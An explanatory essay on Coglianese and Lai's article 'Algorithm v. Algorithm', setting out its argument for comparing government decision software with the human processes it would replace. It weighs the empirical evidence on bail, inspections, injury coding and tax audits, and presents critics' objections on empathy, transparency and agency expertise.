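# Coglianese and Lai's "Algorithm v. Algorithm" on human and machine decisions in government

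## What does "Algorithm v. Algorithm" argue?

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* is a 2022 law review article by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai about when government agencies should let software take over decisions that officials now make. Most of these decisions are routine, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit, which factory an inspector should visit, or whether a tax return is in order. By 2022 a large literature warned of what could go wrong if computers made them. Coglianese and Lai take the warnings seriously but object to the standard behind them. Officials tire, forget and act on prejudice, so an agency that rejects a computer system for its flaws is left with a human system that also has flaws. They argue that the agency should ask which of the two would do the particular job better.

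### Where the article came from

Coglianese teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and heads its research programme on regulation. Lai earned a neuroscience degree at Princeton before studying law at Penn, according to her biography at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and she wrote her undergraduate thesis on cognitive biases in legal decisions. Her background may explain why so much of the argument concerns the brain.

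The argument of "Algorithm v. Algorithm" began in a 2020 report, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, which Coglianese wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. He credits Lai with major contributions to its first two parts, which deal with the limits of human decision-making and the promise of machine learning. The other two cover the law and the choice an agency has to make. ACUS drew on the report for an official statement on agencies' use of AI, published in the Federal Register in January 2021. That March, Coglianese (2021) gave a talk at Harvard's Kennedy School titled "algorithm versus algorithm" and said he and Lai were turning the report into an academic article.

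The Duke Law Journal published "Algorithm v. Algorithm" in a 2022 symposium issue, alongside pieces by Cass Sunstein, Mason Marks, Sofia Ranchordás and Ryan Calo. The symposium, *Automating the Administrative State*, took place online that February, and Yale's Information Society Project and Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center co-sponsored it. Coglianese and Lai also published two companion pieces that year, the paper *Assessing Automated Administration* for the Oxford Handbook on AI Governance and the short essay *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* in The Regulatory Review. Their wording of the argument varies across the three pieces, and in a few places the difference matters.

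### Machine learning and the complaints against it

Coglianese and Lai define an algorithm as a series of steps that leads to a result, so a cooking recipe and a computer program both count. A *digital algorithm* is one that a computer carries out. The kind that interests them is *machine learning*, which is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict.

Machine learning requires a person to specify less of the model than older statistical methods do. Suppose a city wants to predict which of its water pipes will leak. An analyst using traditional methods picks the factors that seem to matter, such as the pipe's age and material, chooses a formula that combines them, and fits the formula to past leaks. With machine learning, the analyst still states what to predict, supplies the records and tunes the training, but the software searches the records for the combination of factors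 that best predicts leaks. In supervised learning, each record is labeled with the outcome, such as whether the pipe leaked, while in unsupervised learning the software sorts unlabeled records.

The resulting model can be very accurate but very hard to interpret. Coglianese concedes in the report that such models do not generally support claims about causes, and that officials cannot use them to give a compelling reason for the precise result in a given case. This matters less for a decision about a pipe than for one that takes away a person's benefit, because the person is owed an explanation. Most of the criticism starts with decisions of the second kind.

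Coglianese and Lai dispute the suggestion that the problems critics see in digital algorithms are new, though Coglianese told the Harvard audience that the concerns were serious. The paper groups the critics' complaints into four kinds. Digital algorithms are so *complex* that their own designers often cannot predict how they will behave. They are *inscrutable*, so a person refused benefits or parole may never learn why. They are prone to *bias*, because a model that learns from past decisions can reproduce the discrimination in them. They are *unaccountable*, because when a machine decides, there may be no official who has to answer for the result.

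### The argument step by step

The case comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People and institutions in government already decide by algorithms.
2. These human algorithms often fail, and it is often hard to see how they produced a result.
3. The right test of a new system is how it compares with the process it would replace.
4. At some tasks, digital algorithms can be more accurate, more consistent and faster than people.

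"Algorithm v. Algorithm" concludes that agencies should decide case by case whether to automate a task, and should do so only where machine learning can work and demonstrably improves on what officials do now.

### Two senses of "human algorithm"

Coglianese and Lai use *human algorithm* to mean two rather different things. The first is the brain's processing, which works through networks of neurons and inspired the designers of artificial neural networks, a form of machine learning. The second is official procedure. A US agency that wants to make a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final rule. Legislatures and courts also follow set steps to produce statutes and judgments. Coglianese concludes in the report that any state under the rule of law is "a government of algorithms".

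The word "algorithm" fits procedure easily, because the steps are written down in order, anyone can look them up, and a legislature can change them. But nobody can write down the steps by which a judge comes to disbelieve a witness, and calling that an algorithm makes a loose claim about how minds work. In the report, Coglianese writes that mental processes "can be understood in algorithmic terms", and he puts the word in quotation marks when he first applies it to present-day government. The abstract of the Duke article uses it without quotation marks.

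The argument depends less on the word "algorithm" than the title suggests. Premise 2 still holds if one writes simply that officials and institutions often make mistakes and cannot fully explain themselves. Premise 3 is ordinary policy analysis and would apply equally well to a choice between two filing systems. Premise 4 needs the word only for computers, where nobody objects to it. The conclusion therefore follows from the other premises without premise 1. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai lay out the general case for automation by referring to human decision-making, without mentioning human algorithms.

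Calling human decision-making an algorithm helps answer the objection that computers bring new problems to government. If an official's brain is also an opaque network that has absorbed the prejudices around it, then opacity and bias are not unique to computers. It is a separate dispute whether officials and computers are alike in the ways that matter to a claimant, such as giving reasons.

### How officials and institutions fail

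The failings on Coglianese and Lai's list fall into three groups.

"Algorithm v. Algorithm" first covers the physical limits of human decision-makers. Working memory holds only about four items at once. People also tire, act on impulse and misperceive things, and their memory declines with age. As an example from government, Coglianese spoke in the Harvard talk about federal judges, who have no retirement age. He cited a report by the news organisation ProPublica about judges who could not remember how to get out of their own courtrooms.

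Then there are cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts. The list is long:

- **Availability bias:** treating whatever comes to mind most easily as the most common or most important thing.
- **Anchoring:** letting an estimate stay close to the first number one happened to see.
- **Hindsight bias:** believing, once the outcome is known, that it was predictable all along.
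- **Loss aversion:** minding a loss more than one would enjoy a gain of the same size.
- **Present bias:** giving the future too little weight.
- **System neglect:** reacting to a signal without enough regard for the system that produced it.
- **Overpersuasion:** giving way to superficial or irrelevant appeals.
- **Racial and gender bias:** whether open or unconscious.
- **Confirmation bias:** seeking out and favouring evidence for what one already believes.

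The best of the government examples is the one for confirmation bias. An agency has to publish its proposed rule before it hears from the public, and Coglianese asked how open-minded officials can be about the comments once they have committed themselves. The example involves both senses of "human algorithm" because the legal procedure creates the conditions for the mental error. Training officials better would not change that procedure.

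Groups have problems of their own. In *groupthink*, members keep their doubts to themselves because they want consensus. In *social loafing* and *free riding*, they put in less effort and leave the work to others. Even a diligent group can be unable to settle on a choice, since one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Coglianese and Lai cite the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, as an example of group failure. President Kennedy and his advisers asked few questions about risks or fallback plans and did not invite other views.

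The Bay of Pigs is a vivid example of human failure but a poor candidate for automation, because it happened once and left software no stock of similar cases to learn from. Coglianese and Lai do not necessarily claim that AI would have prevented such disasters, only that human judgment had a large part in them. The failings that matter for the choice between people and machines are more routine, such as long queues and similar applicants who get different answers. How common these failings are, and how much software could reduce them, are questions for the empirical studies.

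As for opacity, Coglianese observes in the report that it is often hard to tell how a collective decision came about. In the talk he added that individuals tend to rationalise and are reluctant to admit their biases. An official's stated reasons may therefore differ from the actual ones.

### The comparative test

In the 2020 report, Coglianese makes the comparison by asking the reader to imagine a system that is found to award benefits arbitrarily, or to prefer white applicants to black ones. Everyone would rightly condemn it. He then says that the United States has used such a system for decades, and that its "technology" is human. He means the Social Security Administration's disability programme, which relies on more than a thousand adjudicators.

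How accurately the passage describes the programme depends on the evidence of uneven and biased awards, but its logic does not. If bias is a reason to reject a computer system, it is also a reason to reject a human one, so the presence of bias alone cannot settle the choice. An agency has to know how much bias each system produces. It therefore needs a *status quo baseline*, the measured performance of the existing human process, to compare with a proposed replacement. The alternative is to compare the replacement with what Coglianese calls a "Platonic ideal", which no agency has as an option.

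Coglianese presses this point because of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. People also seem to forgive machines less readily for their mistakes. He therefore expects agencies to find it harder to decide to substitute a machine for a person than to do the technical work of making the machine accurate.

### What digital algorithms might do better

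Accuracy here means correctly predicting things such as whether a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit or whether a factory is breaking the rules. Software can weigh far more variables at once than human working memory allows, and it is also fast. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lai mention that in early 2022 the Internal Revenue Service estimated it still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's tax returns to process, and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through the paper.

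An algorithm can make decisions more consistent without making them less biased. The title of Sunstein's article in the same issue, "Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", distinguishes *noise*, which is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases, from *bias*, which is error in one direction. If one algorithm decides every claim, in place of some two thousand judges and officials with their own habits, much of the noise goes, but the bias may remain. A model that undervalues one group's claims will do so in every office in the country. Coglianese and Lai answer that a fault in a single shared system may be easier to correct than the habits of a large staff, which is plausible if someone is looking for the fault.

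In both the report and the talk, Coglianese concluded that nothing in US administrative law bars agencies from using machine learning in principle, though an agency can still break the law by using it badly.

### What Coglianese and Lai do not claim

Coglianese and Lai argue that a task must meet certain preconditions before machine learning is a plausible substitute for people: a precise goal, enough data, and data that still match the world. The agency must then show that the system improves on the status quo. They add that the officials who make this choice have the same foibles as everyone else. They do not claim that machines always decide better. In a passage that appears in *ALGORITHM vs. ALGORITHM*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of the article, they write that the human mind is well suited to quick reactions to what the senses take in.

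Coglianese and Lai make a stronger claim in *Assessing Automated Administration*, where they write that the limits of human decision-making "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools". Similarly, the abstract of a conference version of the article describes agencies as choosing between the human status quo and a "significantly more promising" application of machine learning. Their argument does not support either statement. The failings of officials are a reason to look for something better, but they are not evidence that a computer would do a given task better, and a computer may fail for different reasons. Coglianese and Lai recognize this later in *Assessing Automated Administration*, where they warn that AI tools can introduce new errors and can learn from data that already contain human biases. Their premises can support the narrower claim in the Duke abstract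 that human decisions will prove far more problematic "in some cases".

Coglianese had opponents in mind even for this modest conclusion. When the chair asked at the end of the Harvard talk what agencies had raised most often about the report, Coglianese spoke of agency lawyers, who tend to be cautious and to resist change. He was addressing these lawyers, and he wanted them to start by admitting that the current system has faults too, and then to work with their colleagues on anything that could do better.

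## How good is the evidence that officials decide badly and algorithms do better?

"Algorithm v. Algorithm" bases its argument partly on the claims that officials often decide badly and that software can do some of their tasks better. Studies can test both claims. Most of the evidence about officials comes from decisions they actually made, while much of the evidence about software comes from simulations, in which researchers take old cases and work out what would have happened if a model had decided them.

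### Parole rulings before and after meals

In the 2020 report, Coglianese relies on a study of Israeli parole hearings for evidence about fatigue. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose working day had two food breaks. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Coglianese (2021) called the effect "well documented" in the Harvard talk.

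The pattern is in the data, but fatigue may not be the cause. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in a published reply that the cases were not heard in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they win parole less often at any hour. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

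Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a separate doubt about the size of the effect. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge who expects a case to be slow may leave it until after the break, so the last slots before a meal fill up with quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the drop without any fatigue. The drop is also suspiciously large, since taken at face value it means that hungry judges refuse almost everyone, however strong the case.

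The study is weak evidence about fatigue, and Coglianese would have done better to leave out "well documented". The wider premise can still hold without the study.

### Disability judges in Dallas

The evidence on disability benefits is stronger. In 2011 TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University, compared the fifteen busiest judges in one Dallas office of the Social Security Administration. One granted fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%. Judges between these extremes also differed a lot. According to Coglianese, three of the fifteen granted no more than 30% and three others granted more than 70%.

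If an office assigns claims to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix, so large differences in grant rates must come mostly from the judges. When two judges would decide the same claim differently, at least one of them is wrong. The grant rates do not reveal which one, so they measure noise rather than bias. The Social Security Administration sharply disputed aspects of the study, as Coglianese acknowledges in a footnote. The talk also overstated the finding somewhat by presenting the 10% and 90% figures as a fact about the agency's judges in general.

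Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists who study algorithms in criminal justice, conclude from the empirical literature that criminal court judges also differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant.

Coglianese and Lai should have treated the evidence of racial bias more carefully. They write that judges' sentencing decisions vary systematically with the defendant's race, and cite a 2014 study of US federal cases by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr. Rehavi and Starr found that black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, but they traced most of the gap to prosecutors, who more often charged black defendants with offenses that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. An algorithm that replaced the judge would not remove that part of the gap.

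### Bail and the missing outcomes

The most careful of the studies on algorithms is about bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used several hundred thousand New York City cases to test whether a model could choose better than judges which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that the model could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing.

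Any such estimate has to deal with missing outcomes. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. If the model would have released someone the judge jailed, researchers cannot check whether the model was right. They could guess from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have had a good reason for jailing this defendant that is not in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

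Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by using the differences between judges:

1. Courts in New York assign cases to judges more or less at random within a given courthouse and shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants.
2. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The outcome is known for every one of them.
3. The model ranked these defendants by predicted risk. The researchers then "jailed" the riskiest on paper, one after another, until the release rate had dropped to that of a stricter group of judges.
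4. They compared the defendants who were still free with those whom the stricter judges had released.

The method doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, because the model only chooses additional people to jail from among those a judge had released. At the same release rate, the people released under the model did better than those released by stricter judges, so the stricter judges were evidently not just jailing the next riskiest people.

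The 41.9% figure depends on a stronger assumption than the comparison between strict and lenient judges does. A model that cuts jailing has to release some people whom judges jailed, and the researchers filled in the missing outcomes for these defendants using released defendants who looked similar. They then tested how much the result depended on doing so.

The main analysis counts a missed court date as "crime" because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and a possible reduction in racial disparities.

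These results come from a simulation that releases defendants according to the model's ranking. Coglianese obscures this in the 2020 report, which lists the 41.9% among things that algorithms "can achieve". Two years later, Coglianese and Lai wrote more carefully that algorithms "could be expected to" have this effect if courts applied them to bail.

A model's measured advantage over people also depends on how the experiment is designed. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US courts use, was right 65% of the time. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. When they stopped telling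 participants after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely learn, the participants fell further behind. Algorithms also did better when both sides had more information about each defendant. Both experiments tested laypeople reading summaries, so neither measures how well judges predict.

### Water-pollution inspections

In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection under US water-pollution law. Coglianese and Lai cite the paper for the claim that machine learning could increase the number of violators found by as much as 600%, but they do not state the baseline. In the talk, Coglianese said the improvement was over "just a random selection" of facilities.

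That undersells the study, because Hino and colleagues compared their model with current inspection practice, as Coglianese's own test requires. They calculated that inspectors would find over seven times as many violations if they were sent to the riskiest facilities, which is the source of the 600% figure.

An agency could not realistically run its inspections that way, because facilities that knew the model rated them as safe could pollute without much fear of a visit, and because each state has its own inspection budget. When Hino and colleagues gave every facility some minimum chance of an inspection and kept to the state budgets, the number of violations found only doubled. That 100% increase would still be a very good result for an enforcement agency, and it is the figure Coglianese and Lai should have quoted.

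Outcomes are missing here as well. The model learned from facilities that inspectors had visited, and nobody knows what they would have found at the rest. The extra violations are the sum of the model's predictions, and someone would have to send inspectors to find out whether those violations exist.

### What the 81% measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's main source of data on work, collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries a year. Each one needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event that caused it and the object or substance responsible. If a nurse strains her lower back while catching a patient who slips, the strain is coded 1233 and the lower back 322. Staff assigned all the codes until 2014, when the Bureau began using software trained on past cases to assign some of them.

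Coglianese told the Harvard audience that the software could assign "about 81% of these reports more accurately than humans". This conflates two findings. The 81% is the share of codes that the software assigned. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (SOII is the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses), the 2018 figures range from 59% of event codes to 94% of codes for the nature of the injury, and the five main codes average 81%. The 2020 report correctly states that the system assigned 81% of all codes and was also, on average, more accurate than a trained person.

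The evidence for the second finding comes from *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (2017) by Alexander Measure, an economist at the Bureau. Measure took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011 and hid the codes that staff had originally given them. Three experts from different regions recoded each case, and national experts settled the disagreements. Measure then used the experts' answers to score both the original staff codes and a neural network trained on 1.2 million other cases.

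| Code | Staff process, 2011 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Overall the network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the staff. Its average accuracy on the five main codes was also 81%, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The staff made errors because the task is hard to do consistently, not because they were careless. Their codes had already gone through automated checks and reviews at state and national level. When Measure compared the experts, pairs of them agreed only 70.4% of the time. A worker described as "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupations, and more computing power can't settle which is correct.

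Both the network and the staff did much worse on rare codes. On a 100-point measure that weights rare and common codes equally, the network scored 44 for events and the staff scored 32.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the coding between software and people. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, explains that the model attaches a probability to each code it proposes. If the probability is above a threshold, the Bureau uses the code. Otherwise, a person decides. To set the threshold, the Bureau can test different values on the expert-coded cases and keep the one that gives the best combined result. The method also holds back a sample of cases for continual rechecking. The software's share of occupation coding fell from 90% in 2019 to 65% in 2020, then rose to 81% in 2021, the year the Bureau moved to a newer type of language model.

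This is Coglianese and Lai's best support for the premise that software can do better. Measure compared the model with the process it was replacing, on cases with an agreed answer, and the agency uses such models every year. But the task is a low-stakes one, since the code for a strained back doesn't determine whether anyone goes to jail or loses a pension.

### Results from tools in use

Coglianese warns in the report that simulated gains may not last. His example is medicine, where many of the studies that found software better than doctors at reading scans had weak methods or had not tested the software in real-world conditions. Among government tasks, bail has the best evidence on whether simulated gains last, and the results are much less impressive than the simulation.

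In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but produced only a small increase in releases, which wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose, and racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson accounted for regional trends. However, Kentucky's tool was a simple points score that judges were free to ignore, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a good model made the decisions.

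A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, another points score, by showing it to the judge in some cases and withholding it in others. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. Some signs suggested that it helped the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women.

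In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and an algorithm alone, which is closer to Coglianese and Lai's question. The score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Following the score alone would have produced less accurate decisions than the judge's, as would following a large language model that the researchers tried in its place. That language model is now old, so its result is weak evidence about current systems. The result for the score is harder to dismiss, because courts across the United States use it. It does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model was far more elaborate and drew on far more data. But an agency that buys an off-the-shelf tool cannot assume it will get the gains that researchers found with a different one.

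In an experiment with hypothetical cases, risk scores created a disparity against poorer defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes how judges read descriptions of defendants, with only some of the judges also seeing an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of a jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones.

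Computers already do much of the selection for tax audits. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audits black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The agency does not record race, so the selection was blind to it and the researchers had to infer it. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. When the researchers simulated other ways to select these claimants, models that looked for wrongly claimed credits tended to audit black taxpayers at a higher rate, while a model that looked for the most unpaid tax did not. The disparity therefore depended a good deal on what people had programmed the computer to look for. The study did not include a comparison with officials who picked returns by hand, so it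 does not show whether they would have been fairer, but it does show that a consistent, nationwide system that is blind to race can still treat black taxpayers very differently.

### Which tasks the evidence covers

The tasks in these studies all involve sorting a large number of similar cases, where a fact can later prove each choice right or wrong, such as whether the defendant returned to court or the factory exceeded its limit. The case for software is strongest where the answer is easiest to check, as with injury codes. It is weaker where a human decision prevents some outcomes from being observed, and weaker still where the software only advises.

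The most striking figures on human inconsistency are about disability claims, but none of the studies above shows software deciding those claims better than judges do. This would be hard to show because no later event reveals whether a claimant was truly unable to work, whereas researchers can check whether a released defendant turned up in court. A model trained on past awards would also learn from the same judges who disagree with one another. The software that Coglianese describes at the Social Security Administration does more modest jobs, such as picking out claims that are likely to succeed so that they can move faster, and helping to improve the writing of decisions.

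Coglianese and Lai offer evidence of human failure in writing regulations and in one-off decisions like the Bay of Pigs, but no test of software against people in either case. The Federal Communications Commission used software to sort the 22 million comments it received on its internet rules, but its officials still had to decide what the rules should be.

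## Is it fair to compare officials with algorithms?

The studies of bail, inspections and injury codes score people and software on the same measure. Some critics think this comparison misses much of what people want from a government decision. None of the main critics wrote in reply to "Algorithm v. Algorithm", and most published before it or in the same year. They object to this type of argument in general, but their objections bear on two of the paper's premises: that officials already decide by algorithms, and that a new system should be judged against the process it would replace.

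### Whether people and software do the same job

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument". They cite Sunstein's symposium article and a paper by Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor as examples, but not "Algorithm v. Algorithm". They accept that people often decide badly, but object that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so comparing the two is like comparing apples and oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones".

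Solove and Matsumi's best example is sentencing. Software can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that should count towards the sentence, because that depends on what punishment is for. They doubt that the length of a sentence can be "accurate" in the way that a guilty verdict can. They also worry that courts that have a tool for predicting reoffending will give its predictions too much weight. Prison can also make a person more or less likely to reoffend, so the sentence affects the outcome that the software is predicting.

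Coglianese and Lai can reply that their preconditions already exclude many such tasks. They write in *Assessing Automated Administration* that vague goals such as fairness or reasonableness lack the mathematical precision that machine learning needs. A court should not automate sentencing if nobody can say exactly what makes a sentence good.

The reply is weaker than it looks because an agency can meet the requirement by changing the goal. Coglianese and Lai suggest that an agency could define fairness as giving favourable results to racial and gender groups in proportion to their share of applicants. That definition is precise, but many people would say fairness means something else. Measuring how well the software meets its goal won't show whether that goal is the one in the law, so someone still has to check.

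Solove and Matsumi also object that software favours facts that fit in a database. This is true of a risk score but less true of a current language model, which can read a doctor's notes or a claimant's letter as written. Their point about value judgments is now stronger than their point about data, because reading the letter does not settle how much leniency its writer deserves.

### Listening and forgiveness

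*Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás 2022), an article in the same Duke issue, is about people who make mistakes on government forms. Ranchordás defines empathy as the ability to understand and respond to another person's situation, which is more than feeling sorry for them, and argues that agencies should show it at two points. The first is when they design a service, so that people with poor reading or computer skills can cope with it, and the second is when they decide whether to forgive an honest mistake.

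One of the article's examples is a mentally ill Korean War veteran who missed a 120-day appeal deadline by fifteen days. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the deadline did not have to be enforced rigidly. A program with the deadline written into it would have rejected his appeal.

Ranchordás also describes two scandals. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS searched unemployment claims for fraud, treated small mistakes as signs of it, and had an error rate of 93%. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities relied on algorithms when they wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a simple administrative error. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

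The Dutch case doesn't reflect well on people either. A parliamentary inquiry found that the legislation left little room for individual circumstances. Officials trusted the system's results, and the courts failed the families who appealed. People at every stage could have noticed the injustice. MiDAS would have failed Coglianese and Lai's test, because a trial comparing its decisions with those of experienced staff should have exposed such a high error rate.

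Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, concedes that an automated government might lack empathy. He opposes a right to a human decision because it would keep all the flaws of human decision-making just to preserve empathy. He would rather have courts develop a right to human empathy. Software could then make decisions while officials, with less paperwork, spent more time with the people affected. He cites an estimate that US federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with customers and others outside their agencies.

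This is a good answer for someone who needs an explanation or help with a form, but it would not have helped the veteran, who needed a person with the power to excuse his late appeal. Agencies may also prefer to keep the savings. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to cut more than 400 workers.

### Whether people are black boxes too

Like Coglianese and Lai, the law professor Aziz Huq thinks that people are opaque too. Huq, whose work is the subject of The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, doubts "whether a transparency gap exists".

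John Zerilli and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), that it is a double standard to demand a detailed account of a machine's inner workings. People explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and are not expected to describe what their neurons were doing. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), suggest a reason for the double standard. Participants felt they understood human decisions better than algorithmic ones, at least partly because they projected their own way of deciding onto other people.

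Coglianese offers an analogy from food safety. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate but does not have to explain how it works. By the same reasoning, an agency could justify a model by showing that it works as designed and performs at least as well as the current process.

The thermometer analogy is sound for injury codes, where experts can check the answers. But a claimant who disputes a model's prediction that she is fit for work can't check it with a second instrument, as a company can when it disputes an inspector's temperature reading. Temperature is also what the law regulates, whereas a risk score is a guess about what someone will do, based on other people's records.

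Jocelyn Maclure, in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), rejects the comparison between brains and neural networks altogether, because officials reason within institutions that can make them give reasons, hear the other side and submit to an appeal. This is a problem for premise 1, which uses one name for both the brain and official procedure. The procedure is mostly open, and one of its purposes is to make up for the brain's opacity, so an official looks as inscrutable as a neural network only if one ignores the procedure.

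The reasons officials give may be rationalisations, as Coglianese told the Harvard audience, but a claimant can still contest them. If a judge writes that a claimant can lift twenty kilograms, the claimant can bring a doctor to show that she cannot, whatever the judge's real motive was. A general description of the model would give her nothing to rebut. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), also defend a higher standard of transparency for machines in some situations, including automated transport.

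An agency could still use software and show claimants the data it used about them, let them correct it, and let them appeal to someone who can change the result. It would then be comparing one institution with another, which is fairer than comparing a model with a human brain.

### Why agencies have power at all

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care each disabled resident needed and had an algorithm decide instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or a toilet. In court, officials admitted they did not know how the algorithm worked and often lacked the expertise to detect the errors the residents' side had found. A federal court ordered the department to stop using the algorithm.

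Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, use the case to ask why agencies should have power. The usual answer is that the world is too complicated for legislators, so they delegate to agencies that have expertise and can adapt. If officials pass the decision to software they can neither explain nor check, they have given up the qualities that justified the delegation.

Coglianese replies that accurate software is a form of expertise. He mentions the Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm because it was better than experienced psychiatrists at predicting which veterans were at high risk of suicide. That is a fair answer where an agency can test the predictions, but it is no defence of Arkansas, whose officials could not tell good results from bad ones.

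Comparing officials with algorithms one task at a time can miss a further risk. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, warn that badly managed AI can erode the human expertise inside agencies. If an agency automates each task that software does better and lets the experienced staff go, each choice may be right by Coglianese and Lai's test, but the agency may still end up with nobody who can tell when the software has gone wrong.

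Calo and Citron want agencies to choose tools that strengthen the case for having agencies, but they are not against technology. Coglianese and Lai could fairly easily add that standard to their own criteria.

### What US law allows

Coglianese and Lai respond to many of these worries by going through the main US legal doctrines and explaining why none of them bars automation in principle.

When Congress delegates power to an agency, the Constitution requires it to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese and Lai argue that machine learning would be easier to justify, since it cannot run without a mathematically exact goal. But where the statute is vague, someone other than the legislature has to write the exact version. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system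 that applied more than 900 rules the public had never had a chance to comment on. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid cover on the basis of income and asset limits that no law authorised.

In *due process* cases, courts follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh the interest of the person concerned, the risk of a wrong decision, and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lai expect automation to pass this test easily if it reduces both errors and costs. They are probably right about the test, but Coglianese concedes elsewhere that it takes almost no account of whether anyone listens to the person or shows concern for them.

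On transparency, Coglianese and Lai think an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how the algorithm works and what data it uses. They expect courts to defer to the agency on technical matters. The Supreme Court later ended its deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024), but that ruling did not concern technical judgments.

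Coglianese and Lai's discussion of equal protection is less reassuring. They write that people who accuse an algorithm of discrimination will face an "uphill climb" because it is hard to show what part race played in a machine learning model's result. This difficulty makes automation safer for the agency, but it gives people whom the model has treated unfairly a reason to prefer a human decision.

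They also cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin defendant objected to the judge's use of COMPAS at sentencing, arguing in part that the score reflected statistics about other people. The state's supreme court allowed the score because it gave the judge "more complete information" and was not the deciding factor in the sentence. The case supports using software to inform decisions but offers little support for letting software make them, since the court relied on the fact that a judge had decided the sentence.

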